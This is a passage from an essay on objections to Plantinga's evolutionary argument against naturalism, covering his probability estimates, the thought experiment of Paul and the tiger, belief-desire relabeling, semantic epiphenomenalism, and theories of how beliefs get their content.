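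The tiny probability results almost entirely from the starting value of 0.5. If each of the 1,000 beliefs has a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that at least 750 are true is greater than 0.9999. At 0.75 per belief, that chance is roughly even, and at 0.7 it is less than one in a thousand. With so many independent beliefs, the proportion that are true will almost certainly be close to the chance that any one of them is. Someone who begins with 0.5 has therefore in effect already assumed that about half the creature's beliefs will be true, and the exponent of −58 adds no further evidence that its faculties are unreliable.

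It is also implausible that the beliefs are independent. Independence means that learning whether some beliefs are true gives us no information about the others. If we checked 999 of the creature's beliefs and found them all true, we would still have to give the last one a 0.5 chance of being true. But many of its beliefs come from the same eyes and the same memory, so a fault in either would affect many of them. Plantinga applies the calculation even to a single faculty with 100 beliefs, where independence is hardest to accept.

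Suppose the creature forms all its beliefs by one mechanism, and we think two kinds of mechanism are equally likely. One gives true beliefs 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. Any single belief still has a 0.5 chance of being true. But the chance that at least three quarters of the 1,000 beliefs are true is now about a half, because it depends almost entirely on which mechanism the creature has. Dropping the assumption that the beliefs are independent doesn't show that the creature is probably reliable, and it can also count against the naturalist. If the mechanism had a 0.8 chance of being always right and a 0.2 chance of being always wrong, the near-certainty in the earlier example that the creature is reliable would fall to 0.8. The sensible question is how probable each kind of mechanism is, and we can't answer it by multiplying the chances of separate beliefs.

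### Whether 0.5 begs the question

Plantinga presented a similar estimate as a story about the origin of belief. In *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007), also on the Internet Infidels site, he goes up the scale from creatures without beliefs to the first that have them. In his 2011 book, those creatures resemble worms. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that Plantinga gets the value 0.5 from the principle of indifference, which says that we should give alternatives the same probability if we have no reason to favor any of them.

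The principle can give different answers depending on how we divide up the alternatives. If a creature believes that a berry is red, and the alternatives are that the belief is true or false, the probability that it is true is 0.5. If the alternatives are ten possible colors, the probability is 0.1. The lower figure would help Plantinga's argument more, but he would need a reason to prefer one division to the other.

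Marques Segundo first objects that Plantinga tests reliability by calculating the probability that a great many beliefs are all true. By that test, almost nothing is reliable. Even if each of 1,000 independent beliefs had a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 5 × 10⁻²³. The objection doesn't apply to Plantinga's 2010 calculation, which requires only that three quarters of the beliefs be true.

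Marques Segundo's example of a watchman is more troubling for Plantinga. An employer hires John to spot wanted criminals. Because John has no track record, the employer gives each of his reports a 0.5 chance of being correct, multiplies the chances, concludes that John is unreliable and fires him. The employer has mistaken his ignorance about John for evidence that John is bad at the job. He would make the same mistake if he required only three quarters of the reports to be correct.

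The charge of begging the question concerns the difference between two probabilities. One is the probability that a predator is nearby. The other is the probability that a predator is nearby *given that the creature believes there is one*. Suppose predators are nearby half the time, and the creature believes that one is there on 95 percent of the occasions when it is and 5 percent of the occasions when it isn't. Then the chance that its belief is true is:

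(0.95 × 0.5) / [(0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.5)] = 0.95

We could bring this down to 0.5 only by supposing that the creature forms the belief as often when there is no predator as when there is one. Its belief would then carry no information about predators, which is what it means for the mechanism to be unreliable. So Marques Segundo concludes that Plantinga has assumed what he set out to prove.

An anonymous reviewer objected that nobody can assume anything about a belief-forming mechanism before it has formed its first belief. Marques Segundo replies with the example of a man who has never shot an arrow but has very poor sight and trembling arms. We can already call him an unreliable archer because he would usually miss. In the same way, a brain can be disposed to form true or false beliefs before it has formed any.

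Plantinga's best reply is that he argues for the value of 0.5 rather than merely assuming it. He claims that the truth of a belief makes no difference to whether its neurophysiological properties are adaptive. If so, a mechanism's survival under selection is no evidence that the beliefs it produces are true. We expect some skill from a new watchman because employers try to hire people who can do the job. If an agency chose watchmen only for their appearance in uniform, we would not have that reason to expect them to recognize criminals. Plantinga thinks that unguided evolution likewise selects believers on grounds unrelated to the truth of their beliefs.

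Marques Segundo objects that selection needs variation to work on, but Plantinga describes a population in which every creature is right about half the time. He says Plantinga should instead compare creatures whose mechanisms are right more than 90 percent of the time, half the time and less than half the time, and show that one of the less reliable mechanisms would spread, using the kind of model biologists use to weigh a trait's advantages and disadvantages. Otherwise Plantinga has shown only that false beliefs *could* be adaptive, and the possibility of a successful color-blind animal doesn't show that color blindness probably evolved. Plantinga could reply, much as before, that if truth makes no difference to behavior, the three mechanisms bring the same benefits and selection would not favor the accurate one. Marques Segundo would still want him to show that the benefits are equal, though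 he holds those who think evolution favors true belief to the same standard.

The reply shows that Plantinga does not simply assume his conclusion, but he still has a great deal to prove. An animal that fled at random would waste energy and still get eaten, so selection favors brain states that occur mostly when predators are near. If one of these states is a belief, Plantinga can give it a 0.5 chance of being true only by saying that its content need not have anything to do with predators, even if the state itself occurs mostly when they are near. A materialist who thinks that the content of a brain state depends on what usually triggers it will reject that starting probability, but she then has to explain how the trigger gives the state its content.

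## Different beliefs and desires that produce the same behavior

If creatures' beliefs affect what they do, true beliefs seem like an obvious advantage. A hominid who knows that tigers eat people will run away from them. Plantinga replies that a false belief can lead to the same action if the creature has a suitable desire to go with it.

### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga imagines a prehistoric hominid called Paul, who sees a hungry tiger approaching. Most of us would run because we thought the tiger would eat us and we wanted to stay alive. Paul may run for other reasons. Perhaps he would love a tiger to eat him, but thinks this one probably won't, and runs off to find one that is more likely to. Perhaps he thinks it is a big friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes the best way to pet it is to run away. He may think the tiger is a recurring illusion and have decided to run a mile whenever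 he sees it, to keep his weight down. Or he may think he is about to run a 1,600-meter race and that the tiger's appearance is the starting signal.

Paul escapes in every version, so his escape is little evidence of whether his beliefs are true. But these stories explain only one action, and Plantinga admits that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false while his behavior as a whole remained adaptive.

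Plantinga answers that Paul might be making a systematic error. Suppose Paul wrongly thinks that everything is conscious, and includes consciousness in every description he uses to pick things out. He thinks that the conscious river is high, never simply that the river is high. In another version, which Fitelson and Sober take from Plantinga's 1994 manuscript, a creature thinks "that is a witch-tree" wherever we would think "that is a tree", but acts just as we would. Repeating one mistake in every description makes nearly all the creature's beliefs false without changing its behavior.

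Plantinga adds that religious belief is found nearly everywhere and that naturalists themselves regard it as false but adaptive. He says the real question is what proportion of adaptive beliefs are true. He thinks that for every true adaptive belief, we can easily come up with a false one that would be adaptive in the same circumstances.

### Swapping "eaten" and "alive"

A standard model of choice shows exactly how much beliefs and desires can vary without changing behavior. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Plantinga.

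Suppose that Paul considers the possible outcomes of each action. He multiplies the probability he gives to each outcome by its utility, a number for how much he wants it, and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | action) × utility(outcome)

He then takes the action with the highest value. The table compares an ordinary Paul with a relabeled Paul, who has swapped "eaten" and "alive" in both his beliefs and his desires.

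| | Ordinary Paul | Relabeled Paul |
|---|---|---|
| P(alive \| run) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| P(eaten \| run) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P(alive \| stay) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P(eaten \| stay) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of "alive" | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of "eaten" | 0 | 1 |
| Value of running | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of staying | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the ordinary Paul, running has an expected value of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. For the relabeled Paul, it is (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 1), which is also 0.9, so both run. The ordinary Paul correctly believes that running will probably save his life, while the relabeled Paul believes that it will probably get him eaten, which is what he wants.

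The same thing happens with any number of outcomes and actions. If we rearrange the labels the same way in both the beliefs and the desires, each sum contains the same products in a different order, so every choice stays the same. With ten outcomes there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten labels, and only 46 of them keep at least eight labels correct. Someone who saw only Paul's choices could not tell which assignment he was using, and anyone who tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior faces the same difficulty.

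This relabeling seems to help Plantinga more than his own stories do, because it covers all of Paul's choices at once. But the relabeled Paul still distinguishes the two outcomes, and he is still right that running and staying lead to them at different rates. The philosopher William Ramsey, in a reply to Plantinga summarized in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares accurate beliefs to maps that a creature can steer by. If a printer swapped the names of two towns on a map, the roads would still be in the right places, and a traveler who had made the same swap in her plans would still reach her destination.

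### What Paul learns from the results

So far Paul has made choices without seeing their results, but a real hominid would see them. If he ran away from tigers in order to pet them, he would eventually notice that he never got to pet one.

The relabeled Paul would have a similar problem. Suppose he holds his beliefs as firmly as if he had already seen ten people run from tigers and ten stay, with tigers eating nine of the runners and two of those who stayed. He then watches twenty members of his band meet tigers. Ten run, and tigers eat one of them. Ten stay, and tigers eat eight. Combining these cases with his earlier ones, he now thinks that tigers eat 10 in 20 of those who run and 10 in 20 of those who stay, so he no longer has any reason to run. After another twenty cases in the same proportions, his figures are 11 in 30 for runners and 18 in 30 for those who stay. He still wants a tiger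 to eat him, so he stays where he is the next time he sees one.

Plantinga could suppose that Paul's beliefs about tigers are innate and that no experience can change them. But Paul could then learn nothing new about tigers, and a rival who could learn would have an advantage whenever conditions changed.

Otherwise the relabeling has to extend to perception. When a friend comes back to camp unhurt, Paul must see him as eaten. The same labels are then swapped in both his evidence and his beliefs, so he will revise his beliefs in step with the ordinary Paul, and their choices will never differ.

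Even this is not enough if Paul can reason. He presumably believes that people eaten by tigers do not walk about, ask for food or help carry wood. If his friend does all these things in front of him, Paul has evidence that his friend is alive. To avoid this, he would also have to exchange the labels for walking, asking and carrying, and then for everything connected with them. If he left any out, he might well discover the mistake in the first new situation that connected an exchanged label with an unchanged one. No new situation would reveal the mistake if he relabeled everything consistently.

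But then it is no longer clear that his beliefs are false. Living people cause a mental state in him that leads him to expect them to talk, eat and move around. This looks very much like a belief that they are alive, although philosophers disagree about what gives a belief its content. Experience tends to correct the false beliefs that a partial relabeling clearly produces. It would not correct a complete relabeling, but Plantinga would then need a theory of content on which the beliefs were still false.

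### Zebras without machine guns

The large number of possible false beliefs also matters less than it seems. Fitelson and Sober point out that the probability that a trait will evolve depends on whether it is available as well as on how useful it would be. A zebra with a machine gun could repel lions, but zebras run away instead because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun. Similarly, rather than acting on all 3,628,800 ways of labeling ten outcomes, selection could act only on the ways of forming beliefs that some actual creatures had.

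Fitelson and Sober expect Plantinga to reply that witch-beliefs and other systems of useful false beliefs were available to our ancestors. They answer that this is a substantive claim about the past, and they see no reason to think anyone could defend it successfully. The objection works well against Paul's beliefs about tigers, because being able to imagine a hominid who runs away from animals in order to pet them is no evidence that one ever existed.

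It is less convincing against systematic error. Many human societies have believed that trees and rivers have spirits, so human minds can produce beliefs of this kind. A naturalist who thinks that religion is false but widespread can hardly say that such errors were never available. She also needs some evidence about ancestral minds to show that accurate ways of forming beliefs were available, though her assumption is more modest if accurate perception can develop gradually from simpler abilities to respond to light, food and danger. In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick make the related criticism that Plantinga fails to appreciate adaptive path dependency, meaning that what can evolve next depends on what has already evolved.

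### Law on belief-forming mechanisms

In *Plantinga's belief-cum-desire argument refuted*, Stephen Law (2011) accepts that many combinations of belief and desire could produce any given useful action, and that many of them include false beliefs. He argues that we can still think evolved faculties are probably reliable. A species could perhaps inherit the belief that running away is the best way to pet a tiger, along with a desire to pet tigers. But creatures like us also form new beliefs all the time through perception, memory and reasoning. Law asks what desires would make the beliefs produced by an unreliable faculty useful in general.

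One of his examples is a hominid who reasons counter-inductively, expecting the opposite of what he has observed. He sees that others who eat live and those who stop eating die, so he concludes that he will die if he eats and live if he doesn't. If evolution has also given him a desire to die, he will eat, and his false belief does him no harm. He then sees that those who hunt and forage find food and those who don't find none. By the same reasoning, he concludes that he will get food only if he stays at home. He wants food because he thinks it will kill him, so he stays at home and starves.

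A desire to live would not help him either. He would go hunting believing it would keep him away from food, then refuse to eat what he caught. One reversed desire can make up for one reversed belief, but not for a method of reasoning that reverses every conclusion, because people use some conclusions as steps toward others.

Law makes a similar point about memory. Suppose a hominid believes at breakfast that eating keeps her alive, but by evening misremembers this as the belief that eating will kill her. No desire suits both beliefs. A desire to die, for example, would lead her to eat in the evening, but it would have stopped her from eating at breakfast.

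These examples show that selection would favor consistent reasoning and memory, but not that it would favor true beliefs. A reader raised this objection when Law posted a draft of the paper online. A creature might take in false information, reason about it flawlessly, and still act in a way that helps it survive because its desires were wrong in a way that offset the false information. The fully relabeled Paul is such a creature. He reasons as well as we do, and any errors in his beliefs come from perception, so Law's case depends heavily on Law's account of perception.

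He begins with random errors. If Paul sees a tiger as a rabbit one day, as a chair the next and as a side of beef the day after, no stable set of desires will keep him safe. Desires can compensate more easily for a consistent error, because a Paul who always sees tigers as rabbits needs only a strong desire to run away from rabbits. But if Paul also runs away from real rabbits, he misses out on food.

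Law then describes a harder task. A group of hominids can reach food only by crossing a narrow ledge with a poisonous snake on it. One of them has to distract the snake while another creeps along the ledge and jumps over the snake at the right moment. With some effort, Law invents a false belief that would get the second hominid across. The hominid thinks that a little man will give him a "tickle stick" if he walks carefully along a white line and jumps after 15 seconds, and that eating the stick is the best way to get tickled. But the next time, the food is across a chasm, and the group needs to bridge it with a tree trunk. The same false belief would now send them into the chasm. Law says that anyone who thinks many unreliable kinds of perception could cope with such tasks should provide examples.

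The relabeling illustration gives a general way to construct such examples. The tickle-stick belief fails at the chasm because the hominid treats a chasm and a ledge as the same thing. If he had a different wrong label for each, and had swapped his other labels to match, he would lay the trunk across the chasm when he needed to. Law's difficulty in imagining an example therefore doesn't show that there are none. But this method works only if the relabeling is complete, and then Plantinga again has to explain why the beliefs are false.

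Law also considers perception that is right about some things and systematically wrong about others, such as a faculty that always gets the shapes of objects right and their positions wrong. He thinks the most obvious way for it to evolve would be in two stages. Evolution would first produce creatures that saw both shape and position correctly, then add a mechanism that made everything appear in the wrong place, along with new desires to compensate. The creatures would gain nothing from the second stage, so it would probably never happen.

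Law suggests that creatures with a good memory and sound reasoning could detect a fault in their perception and correct their beliefs, as people who hunt fish with spears do. Water bends light, so a fish looks nearer the surface than it is, and the hunters learn to aim below where they see it. This kind of correction is plausible when sources of information conflict, as when a spear aimed at the fish's apparent position misses, but it would not help someone whose errors were all consistent with one another.

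Law says he has only sketched reasons for thinking that evolved faculties would probably be reliable. He also says he has not refuted Plantinga's argument from systematic error, which he treats as separate.

### Whether a witch-tree belief is wholly false

Suppose a tiger is chasing Paul and he thinks, "That witch-tree has low branches." Under Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions, a sentence about "the so-and-so" is false if nothing fits the description. There are no witch-trees, so if we treat Paul's belief the same way, it is false. Yet he climbs the tree and survives, and it would be odd to say he knew nothing useful about his surroundings.

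We can divide Paul's belief into four claims: there is something over there, it is a tree, it has low branches, and it is a witch. Only the last is false, and Paul would still climb the tree without it. If he were wrong about any of the other three, he might run to an empty patch of ground, a rock, or a trunk he couldn't climb. The true claims explain his escape, and selection would act against anyone who often got such claims wrong.

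Paul's reliability therefore depends on how we count his beliefs. If he has 100 beliefs like this one and we count each as a single belief, none is true. If we count the separate claims, 300 out of 400 are true, which is three quarters, the minimum that Plantinga requires for reliability. We could also say that Paul has made one general mistake, that all trees are witches, and repeated it 100 times, which gives him 300 true beliefs and one false one.

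Plantinga can object that Paul does not hold the true claims separately, because every description he uses includes witchhood. Even if so, Paul must still distinguish trees from rocks and low branches from high ones, and his faculties are accurate about those differences. A visitor who knew about his mistake could rely on his directions to a climbable tree, but she could not rely in this way on the Paul who believed he was starting a race.

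The example also requires that Paul's belief in witches make no difference to what he does. People who believe that trees are witches might fear them, bargain with them or leave them gifts. If Paul did so, his mistake could waste his time and food, and selection could then act against it. If he treated witch-trees exactly as we treat trees, the mistake would neither harm him nor contribute to his success.

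This answer supports trust in the parts of a belief that guide action, but it leaves the other parts without support from selection. Paul and all his descendants could be wrong about witches their whole lives. Naturalism itself makes little obvious difference to how anyone escapes from a tiger, so a naturalist who defends her practical beliefs this way has not yet defended her naturalism.

As Law notes, Plantinga left the argument about combinations of belief and desire out of *Content and Natural Selection*, perhaps because he had come to see its flaws. He may also have decided he didn't need it because, as Law accepts, the probability of reliable faculties is still low if Plantinga's other estimates are right. Those estimates depend on Plantinga's claim that, if naturalism is true, the content of Paul's beliefs probably doesn't affect his behavior.

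## Whether the content of a belief affects behavior

When a woman who expects rain picks up her umbrella, electrical impulses travel from her brain to her arm and her muscles contract. According to semantic epiphenomenalism, what she believes about the rain contributes nothing to this. Plantinga thinks materialists can hardly avoid that view, and he notes that the philosopher Robert Cummins called it the "received view" of how belief relates to behavior.

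### The counterfactual test

A cause has many properties, and only some of them help to explain its effect. Boudry and Vlerick report Plantinga's example of a ball that breaks a window. The ball may be a birthday present, but that isn't why the window breaks. Balls that aren't presents can break windows too, and a stuffed animal usually doesn't, even if it is a present.

Plantinga gives a "rough and ready" test in his reply to Draper for Internet Infidels. One event causes another by virtue of having a property if and only if it would not have caused the other without that property. Suppose a ball that someone received as a present breaks a window. The ball's mass passes the test, because the window would have survived if the ball had been as light as a balloon. Its being a present fails, because the window would have broken even if the owner had bought the ball for himself.

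Plantinga thinks that if naturalism is true, the content of a belief doesn't affect behavior either. In his opening essay for the Internet Infidels debate, he imagines that the brain structure behind his belief that naturalism is all the rage these days had kept all its neural properties, such as how its neurons fire and connect, but had a different content, perhaps that nobody believes naturalism. The same impulses would have traveled down the same pathways and produced the same muscle contractions. Likewise, the woman would still have reached for her umbrella if her neurons had been exactly as they were but her belief had been about the price of bread.

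Plantinga keeps the neurons the same and changes only the content of the belief, but we tested the ball's mass differently. When we imagined a lighter ball, we let its material change too, because its mass depends on its atoms. Changing the mass while keeping every atom the same is impossible, and if we insisted that such a ball would still hit the glass just as hard, we would have to conclude that mass doesn't break windows. If we let the neurons change along with the content, we get a different result from Plantinga's. Had the woman believed that the day would be dry, her brain would have been in another state, and she would probably have left the umbrella at home.

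Plantinga himself applies the test in this more generous way in his reply to Draper, where he grants for the sake of argument that content affects behavior. His counterfactual about unchanged neurons is therefore stricter than the test he states, and a naturalist can reasonably ask why content should have to pass it.

### A calculator with swapped labels

Boudry and Vlerick argue that the stricter test is incoherent. If content depends on neural properties, two beliefs with the same neural properties cannot differ in content. Plantinga's question about what would have happened if they did is therefore about an impossible case.

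They compare him to a man who swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys. He presses the same keys as before, gets the same results and concludes that the calculator works just as well when its keys have different meanings. But he has changed only the labels. A key represents 3 because of its connection to the circuits inside, so the next person who presses the key marked 4 and adds 1 will get 4 instead of 5 and discover the swap.

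Boudry and Vlerick think that beliefs get their content in a similar way, from their connections with desires, other beliefs and actions. If a man doesn't want a snake to bite him and thinks moving away would make a bite less likely, the belief that the snake is dangerous should lead him to move away. If a brain state doesn't have this effect, we were wrong to describe it as that belief. Law likewise sees a conceptual link between content and behavior. Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of "arbitrary content labelling", the assumption that any neural state could have any content. In a book with Michael Tooley, Plantinga did say that beliefs need not even be about the objects that cause them, and "could be anything".

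*Naturalized truth and Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2011) raises the related objection that Plantinga's argument assumes an anti-materialist view of content, and so begs the question against materialism.

According to Boudry and Vlerick, Plantinga has replied that we can reason sensibly about impossible suppositions. Mathematicians do reason this way when they assume something false in order to refute it, but they can say what would follow from their assumption. If having a certain content *is* having certain neural properties, Plantinga asks us to imagine a brain state that both has and lacks the same properties, and it is not clear why we should conclude that the arm would still move.

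### Reductive and nonreductive materialism

Plantinga calls the objection sensible, and he answers it by considering two kinds of materialism. Reductive materialism holds that having a certain content just is having a certain combination of neural properties. He suggests that the combination might be a long list of alternatives:

(P₁ and P₇ and P₂₈ …) or (P₃ and P₁₇ …) or (P₈ and P₈₃ and P₁₀₇ …) or …

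If a belief's content is defined by sets of neural properties, a structure has that content when it has all the properties in at least one set. Content then affects behavior, but Plantinga replies that the neural properties are equally adaptive whether the belief is true or false. He used the same reasoning to give each belief a 0.5 chance of being true.

Nonreductive materialism holds that content is a new property that emerges when a neural structure becomes complex enough. It depends on the neural properties but isn't identical to them. Plantinga gives the same answer here, and in his reply to Draper on Internet Infidels he argues that if neural properties cause content, something like a causal law must connect each neural property with a particular content. God could have arranged these laws so that useful brain states mostly had true contents, but if nobody arranged them, Plantinga sees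 no more reason to expect true contents than false ones.

The charge of incoherence is stronger against Plantinga if reductive materialism is true than if content emerges according to laws of nature. If content emerges that way, we can at least describe a world with different laws, where the same neurons have different content. Muscles in that world might move just as they do in ours, so the stricter test makes sense, and content seems to fail it.

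The environment creates a similar difficulty even for reductive materialists. Plantinga notes that many philosophers think meaning depends partly on what is outside the head. Suppose the woman with the umbrella has a double on another planet, identical neuron for neuron, where the liquid that falls from the clouds looks like water but is something else. If those philosophers are right, the two women have beliefs about different liquids, yet their arms move in exactly the same way. It is therefore possible for the content to differ while the neurons stay the same. But each woman is right about what is about to fall on her, so this difference in content does not make either less reliable.

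The content of beliefs could be reliable without affecting behavior. A tree's shadow doesn't help the tree grow, but if selection favors taller trees, later generations will also cast longer shadows, because a shadow's length depends on the tree's height. Boudry and Vlerick argue similarly that as long as particular contents go with particular neural states, selection for the states also determines which contents become common, even if the contents have no effects.

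Plantinga's estimate of 0.41 depends partly on his giving reliable faculties a probability of only 0.2 if content has no effect on behavior. If neural states that help a creature usually came with true contents, that probability could be as high as the 0.9 he allows when content does have an effect. The weighted average would then be 0.9, however likely semantic epiphenomenalism was. So which contents go with which neural states matters more than whether content affects behavior.

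### Truth and the results of an action

Plantinga's claim that a belief is equally adaptive whether it is true or false also needs care. Boudry and Vlerick point out that the truth of a belief can greatly affect the outcome of an action even if it doesn't affect the action itself. For example, a hominid eats a mushroom because he believes it is safe. His neurons and muscles work in the same way whether he is right or wrong, but if he is wrong, the mushroom may kill him.

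Suppose a bear sleeps in a cave on 20 nights out of 100, and two hominids sleep there every night except when a certain brain state makes them sleep outside. The first hominid has this state on exactly the 20 nights when the bear is there, so she sleeps safely in the cave on the other 80. The second has it on 20 random nights, so on average he avoids the bear on only 4 nights, meets it on 16 and sleeps safely in the cave on 64. The state has the same effect on both hominids' muscles, but the first is much more likely to leave descendants.

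If the content of the state is that a bear is in the cave, the first hominid's belief is true all 20 times and the second's is true about 4 times, so selection favors the hominid with true beliefs. But if the content is that the mangoes are ripe, selection still favors a state that occurs when the bear is there, even though the first hominid may be wrong about the mangoes nearly every time.

Plantinga's argument has two versions. In the first, we keep the content of a belief the same and ask whether its truth matters to survival. The mushroom example shows that it does. In the second, we know only that a neural state is useful, and we ask whether the content that comes with it is likely to be true. Plantinga's remarks about laws in his reply to Draper belong to the second version, and the mushroom example is not a reply to them.

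### Indicators and beliefs

Draper argued that false beliefs would lead to harmful behavior, giving the example of a person sharing a bathtub with an alligator. Plantinga replied by distinguishing beliefs from what he calls indicators. A frog catching a fly has neural structures that receive signals from its eyes, vary with the fly's path and connect with its muscles, so that it flicks out its tongue at the right moment. It can do this whether or not it has any beliefs. The human body also has indicators for blood pressure, temperature and insulin, and people ordinarily have no beliefs about their current levels.

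Plantinga agrees that a species that has survived for a long time probably has good indicators. He denies that we can infer much about its beliefs from this, because a creature's indicators could be right while its beliefs were wrong. A creature in a bathtub with an alligator might think the alligator is a mermaid, or that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. He will still jump out in time as long as his indicators trigger the right muscles.

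The example could mean that the creature has two separate structures, an indicator that makes him jump and a belief about mangoes that has no effect. Biologists would then ask why he has the belief at all. Boudry and Vlerick report the philosopher Evan Fales's argument that the machinery for forming beliefs uses energy and is unlikely to have evolved unless it affected behavior. This is a good reason to doubt that a whole species would have an elaborate system of beliefs that did nothing, although a useless trait can persist if it comes with a useful one.

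Alternatively, a single structure could be both the indicator and the belief. It would occur when alligators were near, make the creature jump out of the bath, and have the content that the creature was eating mangoes. Fales's point about energy wouldn't count against this, because the structure would be useful whatever its content. But it is very odd to call this structure a belief about mangoes, since it is so closely connected with alligators and has nothing to do with fruit.

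Plantinga tries to make this less odd by comparing it to dreaming. When he dreams that he is climbing a rock face in Yosemite, he believes it. The neural state behind this belief is presumably adaptive, yet the belief is false and unrelated to the bedroom he is sleeping in. However, people mostly lie still while they dream, so their dream beliefs rarely guide what they do. The content of dreams also seems to come from waking life, where Plantinga learned what rock faces were by seeing them or hearing about them. Dreams show that useful brain states can have false contents, but not that a creature could have such contents throughout its waking life, when its beliefs control its movements.

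### Path dependency

Plantinga says that finding food and escaping from predators require devices that track the environment, but "do not require true belief, or even belief at all". Boudry and Vlerick think this sentence conflates two claims. An organism can survive without beliefs, as bacteria do, but it doesn't follow that an organism that uses beliefs to decide what to do can survive if those beliefs are false.

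Boudry and Vlerick compare beliefs to wings. Most organisms get along without wings, but most birds depend on them because their ancestors came to rely on flight. Evolution is path dependent in this sense, because what a species needs now depends on how its ancestors came to live. Similarly, they argue that once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, those beliefs must be at least roughly true in the situations that matter to its survival.

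They are right that bacteria are no evidence of how accurate human beliefs need to be. But their comparison works only if a false belief harms a creature as a broken wing harms a swallow. Plantinga could accept everything they say about wings and still deny this. In his view, a creature guided by beliefs needs the right neural states, and whether those states have true contents is a separate question.

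### What connects a neural state with its content

Plantinga made much the same reply to Fales, who had argued in an essay in Beilby's collection that Plantinga had not shown that reliable faculties are improbable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Plantinga found it not remotely plausible that content is "somehow obliged" to depend on the brain and its environment in a way that makes it true, and that he called the idea magical thinking.

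Plantinga is right that a belief's content can depend on a brain state without being true. Suppose a creature has three brain states, one that occurs when a tiger is near, one when food is near and one when rain is coming. Suppose also that the three possible contents are that a tiger is near, that food is near and that rain is coming. There are six ways to match each state with a different content. The content depends completely on the brain state in all six, but the creature is usually right about all three things in only one.

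If causes help to determine content, a state that tigers usually trigger, and that usually leads to flight, is about tigers for that reason. The other five matches would not be real possibilities, so we can't conclude that the chance of the correct match is one in six. Deer tracks carry information about deer and not about owls because deer made them, and we don't need a special law of nature to explain this. On a causal account, the content of a perceptual belief needs no special law either.

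A causal account of content has to leave room for mistakes. Suppose a brain state occurs when a tiger appears, but also when the wind moves the grass. If its content is whatever triggers it, then it means "tiger or moving grass", and the creature is never wrong. If its content is only "tiger", perhaps because avoiding tigers is what made the state useful, then the creature can be wrong. It could even be wrong most of the time, because running from the wind is much less harmful than ignoring a tiger. So a causal account can explain why the creature's beliefs are about its surroundings without guaranteeing that most of them are true.

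Plantinga considers Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) one of the most promising attempts to explain how content affects behavior, but he thinks it fails. One of his objections is that Dretske's theory can't distinguish between logically equivalent beliefs, which must be true or false together. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but a child might count the sides without thinking about the angles. This may be a serious problem for a theory of content, but it gives us no reason to expect false beliefs. If the figure is a triangle, the child is right whether she believes that it has three sides or that it has three angles.

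The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the philosopher Ruth Millikan may already have explained how a belief's truth can help cause behavior, and complains that neither Plantinga nor his critics discuss her account in Beilby's collection. He also compares Plantinga's strategy to older arguments that science could never explain some particular thing. Scientists later explained many of those things, or showed that there was nothing to explain. That history is a reason for patience, but it doesn't show which theory of content is correct or whether the correct one makes most beliefs true.

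In his reply to Draper, Plantinga objects that naturalists cannot just assume that useful brain states have true contents. If they infer this from the human case, they have estimated the probability of reliable faculties given naturalism, evolution and *reliable faculties*, which is high. But a theory of what content is need not rely on that assumption. Philosophers usually hold that such a theory is necessarily true if it is true, and a necessary truth has an objective probability of 1 whatever else we assume. If the correct theory connects the content of beliefs with their usual causes, then P(R | N and E) already reflects this, whether or not anyone has discovered the theory.

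Someone who doesn't know which theory is correct therefore has good reason to say she can't tell what the probability is, but no reason yet to say that it is low or that each belief has a 0.5 chance of being true. To support either claim, Plantinga would have to argue that, on the correct theory, the content of useful brain states is unconnected with the things those states track.

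## Charity and success as guarantees of mostly true belief

Plantinga assumes that a brain state could make a creature behave adaptively whatever the state's content. Several philosophers reply that content and behavior are not so independent, because which belief a state is depends partly on what it makes the creature do or what usually causes it. If they are right, the nature of belief makes it likely that a creature that copes well with its surroundings has many true beliefs.

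### Law's thirsty walker

Stephen Law gave a reply of this kind in "Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief", a 2012 paper reprinted in his *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*. He imagines a man who will die unless he reaches the only available water, five miles to the south. A certain state of the man's brain, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes him walk five miles south. Law argues that this state is likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south, and very unlikely to be the belief that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. So if the man walks south and lives, he probably has a true belief. If a different state sends him north and he dies, he probably has the false belief that there is water to the north. Selection therefore tends to favor true beliefs.

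Law thinks we can know about this link just by reflecting on what a belief is. He uses a points system to show how behavior might contribute to a belief's content, without claiming that behavior settles content by itself. In his example, a state has content X if it scores at least 30 points toward X, and content Y if it scores at least 30 toward Y.

| Property of the state | Points toward X | Points toward Y |
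|---|---|---|
| A: causes useful behavior in situation 1 | +20 | −12 |
| B: has no link to behavior | +15 | 0 |
| C: causes useful behavior in situation 2 | +20 | 0 |
| D: causes harmful behavior in situation 3 | −12 | +20 |
| E: has no link to behavior | 0 | +15 |
| F: causes harmful behavior in situation 4 | 0 | +20 |

A state with only A and B scores 35 toward X and −12 toward Y, so its content is X. If it also has D, E and F, it scores 23 toward X and 43 toward Y, so its content is Y. No single property is essential, but selection favors creatures whose states have A and C over those whose states have D and F, so it also tends to favor content X over content Y.

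Law argues that this would happen even if semantic epiphenomenalism were true. A state is the belief that there is water in a certain place partly because it causes the believer to walk there, whether or not its content does any of the causing. Law adds that this link between what a belief causes and what it is about doesn't depend on materialism, because it would also hold if beliefs were states of an immaterial soul.

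The walk suggests a belief about water only if we already know the man wants water. A man who longed for dung and believed there was a mountain of it five miles south would take the same walk. Law's link therefore doesn't by itself exclude the relabeled Paul, whose beliefs and desires both differ from ours in ways that cancel out.

### Miller's reply to Law

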